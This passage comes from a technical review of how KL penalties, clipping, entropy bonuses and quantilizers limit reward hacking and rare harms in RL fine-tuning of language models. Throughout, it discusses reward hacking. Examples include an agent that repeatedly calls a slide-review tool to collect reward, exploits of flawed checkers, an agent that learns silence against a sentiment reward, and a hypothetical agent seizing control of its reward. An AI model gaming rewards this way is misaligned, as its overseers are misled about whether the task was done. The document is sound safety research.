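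The entropy bonus and the KL penalty also differed in strength. Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by the length of the summary, so that the model could not increase it just by writing more, but did not divide the KL penalty. For a summary of the maximum 53 tokens, even the largest entropy weight comes to 0.5/53 = 0.009 per nat, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. This may be why an entropy weight of zero did as well. A stronger bonus would probably not have been safer, since it would have rewarded improbable text more. The experiments cover one task and small models, with one run per setting, so they are better evidence that an entropy bonus can fail to replace a reference policy than that it always will.

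### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

To train reasoning models, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely. It includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It also clips updates, as PPO does, so that they stop pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion.

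*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. Its developers reasoned that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. They also used a checking rule instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Their published comparison adds other changes to GRPO one at a time but does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

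Clipping still limits each update. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies, if the penalty's weight varies from sample to sample. On five simulated control tasks, the two versions had indistinguishable training curves. A recipe that keeps clipping but drops the reference policy therefore replaces a fixed base policy with a moving one, which slows the policy's change without limiting how far it can eventually move.

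In practice, the model may stay close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a training run of the open model OLMo-2-7B without the penalty, in which the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated over about a million answers. He also describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions close to the original model, and that the divergence on the new task closely predicted how much of its older skills the model forgot (R² = 0.96). This is a good reason to worry less about forgetting, but it is less reassuring about flawed rewards, because the nearest policy with a high reward could be one that exploits the flaws.

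### Entropy collapse

*DAPO*, which dropped the KL penalty, reported that the model's entropy fell quickly and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. It traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

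An entropy bonus is not consistently effective against entropy collapse in language models, according to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026). A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise reports that a bonus with a fixed weight is not enough to prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews work reporting that sampling answers at a higher temperature only postpones collapse.

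*DAPO* instead raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%. Under a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%, so the limit restricts unusual choices much more than established ones. Under a 28% limit, the rare token can reach 1.28% in one update, and after ten updates at the limit it reaches 11.8% rather than 6.2%. *DAPO* kept the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let training push rare tokens down to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the two limits push entropy in opposite directions.

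The developers tested their changes on Qwen2.5-32B, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Adding each change to the previous ones gave these scores:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
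| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

DeepSeek's earlier model from the same starting point had scored 47 after twice as many training steps. The higher clipping limit kept entropy up but accounted for only 2 of the 20 points gained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the same limit for longer training and also found that it helped retain entropy. *UloRL* (2025) instead stopped training on tokens in correct answers when the model already gave those tokens a very high probability. Entropy then rose in all three models tested, but had gradually fallen under ordinary training.

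### What the penalty costs, and what it misses

Some researchers prefer to keep the KL penalty to preserve variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety declines continuously without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. The penalty is worthwhile if the original model is already capable, but it can limit a weak model's improvement. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a KL weight of 0.04 delayed collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts.

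The optimal policy would lose almost no accuracy at that weight. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the loss of accuracy for rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ), where λ is the KL weight. If the reference is right 1% of the time and λ is 0.04, the optimal policy is wrong about once in 700 million answers. The lower accuracy in *PrAg-PO* therefore probably comes from slower learning and less exploration during training, as that paper suggests, and not from the optimum.

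The penalty also protects variety less than its size suggests. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence in both directions. Raising λ sharply reduced KL(π||π0), the divergence in the penalty, but KL(π0||π) fell much more slowly. Suppose the reference uses some method of proof in 10% of its answers, and the trained model stops using it but keeps all other answers in the same proportions. KL(π||π0) is then only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats, while KL(π0||π) is infinite.

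Trainers can also keep the penalty and move the reference. Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Copying the current model into the reference resets the KL penalty to zero, so the model can keep improving. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) studies a simple version in which each round's best policy becomes the next round's reference at a fixed penalty. This is the moving base again, so the exploit in the three-action example would reach 95% after five rounds at λ = 5. A reset also makes any exploit the model has already learned part of its trusted behaviour, so developers would have to check the model before each reset to keep the reference trustworthy.

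### Drift from the sampling policy

By 2026, developers were training many models as agents that use tools over long sessions. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the reference penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. But other forms of regularization were returning to control a different kind of drift.

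One program usually generates the agent's text while another computes the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the model may have changed by the time a long session ends. Training then uses text that was sampled with different probabilities from those of the current policy.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Tmax* when training small open models to work in a computer terminal. Lambert, one of the researchers, reports that training became less stable when sessions went beyond 10 turns, and that they saw no such instability below 5. A small KL penalty towards the reference made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. They used DPPO, which ignores a token during an update if its probabilities in sampling and training differ too much. To reduce this mismatch, they also computed the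 model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best result reported for an open model of that size.

PPO's clipping uses the ratio of a token's new and old probabilities, whereas DPPO uses an estimate of the difference between them. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, the ratio is 10, but the probability has changed by less than 0.01 percentage points. If it falls from 90% to 75%, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the usual clipping limits, although the probability has changed by 15 percentage points. DPPO's measure is therefore less sensitive to numerical noise in rare tokens. Like clipping, it keeps learning stable without anchoring the model to its original behaviour.

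### Does the objective itself favour one kind of answer?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that keeping the KL penalty would not preserve variety even if training worked perfectly. The best policy under the penalty is the Gibbs policy, which is sharply peaked at commonly used temperatures. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. At λ = 0.001, the better answer becomes exp(100), or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus with the same weight gives the same ratio.

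When all correct answers earn the same reward, the Gibbs policy preserves their relative odds under the reference policy. A valid method that was 100 times rarer than another stays 100 times rarer at every λ. Lowering the temperature pushes the probability of wrong answers toward zero but doesn't make unusual correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding the model Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing "1" or "2". Across a range of KL weights, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, mostly "1", which the original model was more likely to write. Their theory predicts less collapse than this, because with equal rewards the exact Gibbs policy would have kept the original odds between the two answers and so would never have switched to favoring "2". The training process must therefore have contributed to the collapse.

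*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a simplified model of training, with no KL penalty, to describe how a language model collapses onto one correct answer. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 20%, another has 10%, and the rest are wrong. The language model produces the first answer twice as often, so training reinforces it twice as often, and its lead grows. The most common correct answer eventually takes all the probability, even though both correct answers earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common answers earn less.

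Another explanation is that a neural network can't represent the full Gibbs policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a low temperature then favours narrow policies. Suppose a network can learn either to give one answer that is always right, at a divergence of 5 nats, or to give many answers that are right 99% of the time, at 1 nat. At λ = 0.001 the objective is 0.995 for the narrow policy and 0.989 for the varied one. At λ = 0.1 the values are 0.50 and 0.89, so the varied policy scores higher. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, which allows a model to miss parts of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters little for a model flexible enough to match the target.

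*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the Gibbs policy gives every action some probability if the reference does. The Gibbs policy does have this property, but an action with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the reward. Their method, MARA, picks the good answer z that is most likely under the reference and gives every other good answer y the reward

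r(z) + λ [ log π0(z) − log π0(y) ].

The bonus exactly cancels the reference's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. In the test with "1" and "2", many runs learned to give both almost equally often. On open-ended questions, MARA's answers to each question fell into 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods. MARA's answers also scored higher than theirs on a reward model not used in training.

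MARA also removes the protection that the base policy gives against rare exploits, so the variety it creates among highly rated answers is desirable only if the ratings are right. In the three-action example, if any action with a proxy reward of at least 1 counts as good, MARA makes the exploit as likely as the second action. At λ = 5 the exploit's probability rises from 0.7% to 10.6%, because MARA corrects for its rarity under the base policy. At λ = 1 the probability falls from 95% to 19%, because MARA also gives no extra weight to reward above the threshold.

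### Reward hacking without a reference

Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which is one reason developers feel able to drop the reference policy. But a program that checks answers can also be wrong. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer. They repaired the faulty tasks where they could and dropped those they couldn't repair.

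*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a failure in a run with no KL penalty. An agent trained to make slides learned to call a slide-review tool repeatedly, because every successful step earned 0.01. The average reward had climbed steadily from −1 towards 0, so the collapse at first looked like progress. The paper lists the missing penalty and the badly designed reward among three causes. A single run without a penalty can't show that a penalty would have prevented the failure.

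*SAGE* (2026) warns more generally that weakening the penalty often leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt. It proposes keeping the reference but reshaping it to allow more uncommon reasoning. The Pythia experiments also support keeping a reference, but they used a learned reward model. None of these results comes from comparing reasoning models trained with and without a reference on the same flawed checker, so it is unclear how much the reference matters in that setting.

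At the weights in common use, a KL penalty is much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing fluent cheating. A model that always uses a trick found in one in a thousand of the reference's answers has a divergence of 6.9 nats. The resulting penalty is 0.35 at λ = 0.05 and 0.007 at λ = 0.001, both less than the reward of 1 for passing a test that the model would otherwise fail. A model that always wrote fifty nonsense tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference, would receive a penalty of about 35 at λ = 0.05.

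## How far a divergence penalty limits rare harms

Even if designers can guarantee that a policy stays within K nats of a trusted base policy, a harm that the base policy almost never causes can still become fairly common. Using a rare trick occasionally takes far less divergence than using it every time, and for serious harms, even occasional use may be too often.

### What a budget allows

Let δ be the probability of a harmful event under the base policy and p its probability under the new one. Sort all outcomes into two groups, those with the harm and those without. Grouping outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so

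p log(p/δ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − δ)) ≤ K.

A policy can reach this limit by scaling up all the harmful outcomes by one factor and scaling down all the others by another. Since p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never below −log 2, there is also a simpler, slightly looser bound:

p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/δ).

For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 1 nat, the simple bound is 12% and the exact bound is 9.5%. The exact limits for other cases follow.

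| Probability under the base policy | Limit at 0.1 nats | Limit at 1 nat | Limit at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A safer base policy helps little, because the limit depends on the logarithm of δ. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, keeping its probability below one in 100,000 requires a budget of 0.000014 nats, which leaves almost no room to learn. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a bound without δ, in which the probability of harm changes by at most √(K/2). At 1 nat, this bound allows a rise of 71 percentage points, so it is much too loose for rare events.

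A fixed penalty on divergence can limit rare events more strictly than a divergence budget. If rewards span a range R and the penalty has weight λ, the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of any event by at most exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 1, a one-in-a-million event stays below three in a million. With λ = 0.05, which researchers have used for language models, the factor is 485 million, too large to protect against such an event. If rewards have no upper limit, no λ gives such a bound.

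### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines unbounded proxy rewards of the form U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), as with financial returns. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero.

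One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds roughly c or more to the expected reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/Pr(U > t)). If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the base policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy raises that probability from one in a billion to 1%, which adds 15 to the expected reward and requires a divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the base policy's probability were e^(−t) instead, even a gain of 10 would require at least 7.6 nats.

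This doesn't increase the true utility if that utility is light-tailed, because the mean of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the divergence is near zero. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The Gibbs policy doesn't exist in this case, because the sum Z is infinite at every temperature.

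The outlook is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. The Gibbs weight exp(U/λ) then splits into exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ), so the policy shifts towards high utility exactly as it would without error. If utility is unbounded, expected utility grows without limit as λ falls.

Independence is a strong condition, and an error that averages zero at every level of utility is not enough. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error has variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then nearly all come from mediocre outcomes with lucky errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never pushes expected utility past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1.)

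Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

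So catastrophic Goodhart does not seem to threaten these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. But light tails don't make the models safe, because the models' errors are probably not independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why overoptimization is common in practice.

They also point out that the catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. With a plain penalty, they expect proxy reward and divergence to grow together, which might still raise utility. They consider a fixed KL target more dangerous, because once the divergence reaches the target, the agent can still raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

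One remedy is to cap the reward. This suits many tasks, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. In the regret guarantees of Hong and colleagues, a known limit on model error plays a similar role, but it must hold for every action, including those the base policy almost never takes, and an exploit would be among those rare actions.

Another remedy is to change the divergence. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* notes that the chi-squared divergence penalizes a shift towards rare actions much more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. If this divergence is limited to 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise only to 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under the same limit on KL. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises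 the order-2 divergence from 11.5 to 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proves that a Rényi budget limits the inflation of rewards whose tails fall like exp(−t^θ), even when the tail is heavy (θ < 1). In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. However, these penalties also make rare good actions harder to learn.

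### When the base policy is an imitation

So far the base policy has been one that the designers trust. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a policy can stay close to such a model without behaving like the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

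Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could predict the data and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(−n). The imitator observes trusted people's actions, and its predictions serve as the base policy for an agent with a flawed utility function. By the theorem, once something unprecedented happens, the agent has available a policy that is nearly optimal under its flawed utility function and diverges only slightly from the imitator.

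The proof pairs each program with a slightly longer one. The longer program makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event, and after it predicts that the person will pursue the flawed utility. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, and no amount of past data can separate them. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the longer programs keep a share of at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief. An agent that acts as they predict therefore has a divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats, over its whole lifetime. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser limit.)

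The number of extra bits depends on how simply one can describe the event, the utility function and one further number, and it includes a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. Cohen and colleagues call this constant small, but a realistic program might well need 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. Few designers would permit a divergence that large. The rare-event bound makes this less reassuring, however, because the agent can also switch with some small probability. Even if switching takes 1,000 bits, a budget of 1 nat allows a 0.15% chance of it.

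More training data helps extremely slowly. As the data covers more of the simple events, the next unprecedented one becomes more complex to describe, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues then trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent earned reward when a small sentiment model scored the student's replies as positive in tone. Mixtral was also the base policy. They could not find a fixed penalty that worked, because the penalty either had no effect or kept the agent from learning anything. They instead built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode into the policy.

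The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to produce a silent student, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. At 20 nats the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small divergence per token can be misleading.

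GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | Base model, 85% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | Base model, 89% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% |

A policy that always stays within some set of conversations needs a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy if the base policy produces a conversation in that set once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They infer that Mixtral gives this behaviour more probability than its training data justifies, because the behaviour is simple.

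This experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, with only a small divergence penalty. But silence is simple for reasons that may not apply to other behaviour. The experiment does not show that nearly optimal plans for a capable agent, such as seizing control of its own reward, are also simple enough that a real language model would not rule them out. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may give such plans far less probability than the ideal imitator would, or more. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a flaw in it should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

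They propose a more cautious imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one model predicts 70% for one action and 30% for another, and a second model predicts 50% for each, the imitator gives the first action 50% and the second 30%. It asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

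With high probability, the set contains the true model of the person, in which case the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent within K nats of the imitator is therefore within K nats of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do. Requests for help become rare, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite even over unlimited time.

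The cautious imitator fixes the imitation but not the rare-event problem. If the person would do something harmful once in a million times, a divergence of 1 nat still allows the agent to do it up to 9.5% of the time. No one knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently, either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

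### Overconfident base policies

Solomonoff's imitator spreads probability over too many actions in unfamiliar situations. Neural networks trained on demonstrations in robotics can have the opposite fault. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied base policies that output a Gaussian over actions, and found that the Gaussian's standard deviation σ₀ collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations.

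The KL penalty includes the squared gap between the two policies' means, divided by 2σ₀², where σ₀ is the base policy's standard deviation. Suppose the agent's mean differs from the base policy's by 0.5 and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 nats if σ₀ is also 0.1, but about 1,300 nats if σ₀ is 0.01. In the second case, the penalty forces the agent to copy the base policy's mean, which is little more than a guess. The penalty's gradient also grows like 1/σ₀² as σ₀ shrinks, which makes training unstable.

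Rudner and colleagues took a base policy that reached 60% of the best performance, kept its means fixed and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. Neither setting a minimum variance nor averaging several networks solved the problem.

Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door, and the base policies differed only in their variances. The agents succeeded at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks and nearly 100% of the time with variances from the Gaussian process. On the HalfCheetah running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15. The extra computation was modest for small datasets, but with 15,000 data points each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

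This helps learning but does not obviously help safety. When the base policy becomes uncertain in unfamiliar states, the penalty barely constrains the agent there, and those are the states that worry Cohen and colleagues. Rudner's agent uses that freedom to explore, whereas an agent with Cohen's cautious imitator would ask for help.

### Overoptimization curves

The theorems describe what a policy could do within a given divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens in training. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

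They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, and by 25 nats the model is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

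Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, with an effect much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

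Later results are more favourable to the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the penalty became unnecessary once the researchers retrained the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

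In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models on the verdicts of language-model judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with this larger judge more often on human-written stories than judges that answered immediately, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight comparisons. Writers trained with the reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, by an average of 130 points against 60 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

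Stories improved by the gold standard as the KL penalty weakened, with the peak rating rising from 357 at λ = 0.1 to 1,122 at λ = 0.002, the lowest weight tested. Raychev and colleagues recorded the divergence too roughly to establish a safe threshold. The gold standard may also have missed flaws in the stories. In one of the highest-rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different judge compared the best outputs of the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

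Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the KL budget should be, given the number of human comparisons M behind the reward model. In their theory, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible gain is about

σ √(2 min(K, log(pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget of K nats lets a policy do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything much better than the best of those. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), extra divergence mostly exploits errors in the proxy.

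Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so their results don't show whether the rule holds in real training.

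If p is 1, the rule recommends a budget of 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats for 300,000. These budgets are meant to maximize average reward on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed, which leaves out rare disasters. With a budget of 12.6 nats, a policy can cause an event every time that the base policy causes only once in 300,000 times.

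## What soft optimization offers to mild optimization, and where the aims differ

AI safety researchers working on mild optimization have proposed a different kind of limit from a KL budget. In a research agenda on aligning advanced AI, Taylor et al. (2016) describe the aim as a system that would "not try so hard". It should achieve its goal pretty well, using plans that are only as clever as they need to be.

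A modest goal does not produce this behaviour. A system whose task is to make only 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it has to make sure it made 1,000. Simon's satisficing does not guarantee it either. If the system needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet that requirement.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. Each action in the top fraction then has probability π0(a)/q, and the rest have none. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets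 whatever probability is left.)

### The same exploit under two soft policies

In the example of a rare exploit among three actions, the exploit and the useful second action have a combined base probability of exactly 10%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore never takes the first action and takes each of the other two with ten times its base probability.

| Policy | Useful action | Exploit | Largest probability ratio | KL from base (nats) | Expected true utility |
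|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 10 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Gibbs policy, λ = 5 | 11.8% | 0.7% | 7.2 | 0.01 | −0.60 |
| Gibbs policy, λ = 1.49 | 10.1% | 43% | 429 | 2.30 | −42.8 |

The quantilizer has over 200 times the KL divergence of the Gibbs policy at λ = 5 but takes the exploit only slightly more often. A Gibbs policy with the same divergence as the quantilizer takes it 43% of the time.

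A quantilizer caps the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a), whereas a KL limit caps the average log ratio. At λ = 5 the Gibbs policy makes the exploit 7.2 times as likely as under π0, but the exploit is still so rare that it adds only 0.0072 × log 7.2 = 0.014 nats to the KL divergence. Nearly all of the quantilizer's 2.30 nats come from the useful action. Capping the ratio at 1/q also limits the KL divergence to log(1/q), but limiting the divergence does not cap the ratio.

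The cap leads directly to a bound on harm. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

Σ π(a) c(a) = Σ π0(a) [π(a)/π0(a)] c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a).

According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know what the harms are. To guarantee a bound of 1/q for every possible harm, a policy must make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, because the harm might come from a single action. The best policy under that restriction gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as possible, which is what a quantilizer does.

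### From a temperature to a cap on harm

A Gibbs policy has a similar cap if the proxy rewards are bounded. Suppose they lie between m and M, and let R = M − m. The probability ratio for an action is

π(a)/π0(a) = exp(r(a)/λ) / Z.

The numerator is at most exp(M/λ). Z is an average of terms that are all at least exp(m/λ), so Z is too. The ratio is therefore at most exp(R/λ), and expected harm is at most exp(R/λ) times the base policy's. In the three-action example at λ = 5, this bound is exp(2) = 7.39, close to the actual 7.19.

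A designer who wants a cap of c can therefore set λ to at least R/log c. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a cap of 10, the minimum λ is about 0.43.

The cap is also related to how much the agent must search. Ortega and colleagues prove their rejection sampler correct by finding the smallest constant c for which π(x) ≤ c π0(x) for every option. If the sampler's target is the highest available utility, c is also the average number of draws. In the example, the agent needs 7.19 draws on average at λ = 5 and about 950 at λ = 1.

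A more general argument covers any agent that draws candidates from the base policy and takes one of them. If each candidate is harmful with probability δ and the agent makes N draws on average, it draws Nδ harmful candidates on average. It can't take a harmful action that it never drew, so it takes one with probability at most Nδ, which is small if the base policy is rarely harmful and the search is short. The argument applies to best-of-n sampling, Simon's satisficing and the Gibbs policy.

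Under the same cap of 7.19, a quantilizer takes the useful action 71% of the time, compared with 12% for the Gibbs policy. The Gibbs policy gives its largest ratio only to the action with the highest proxy reward, which here is the exploit.

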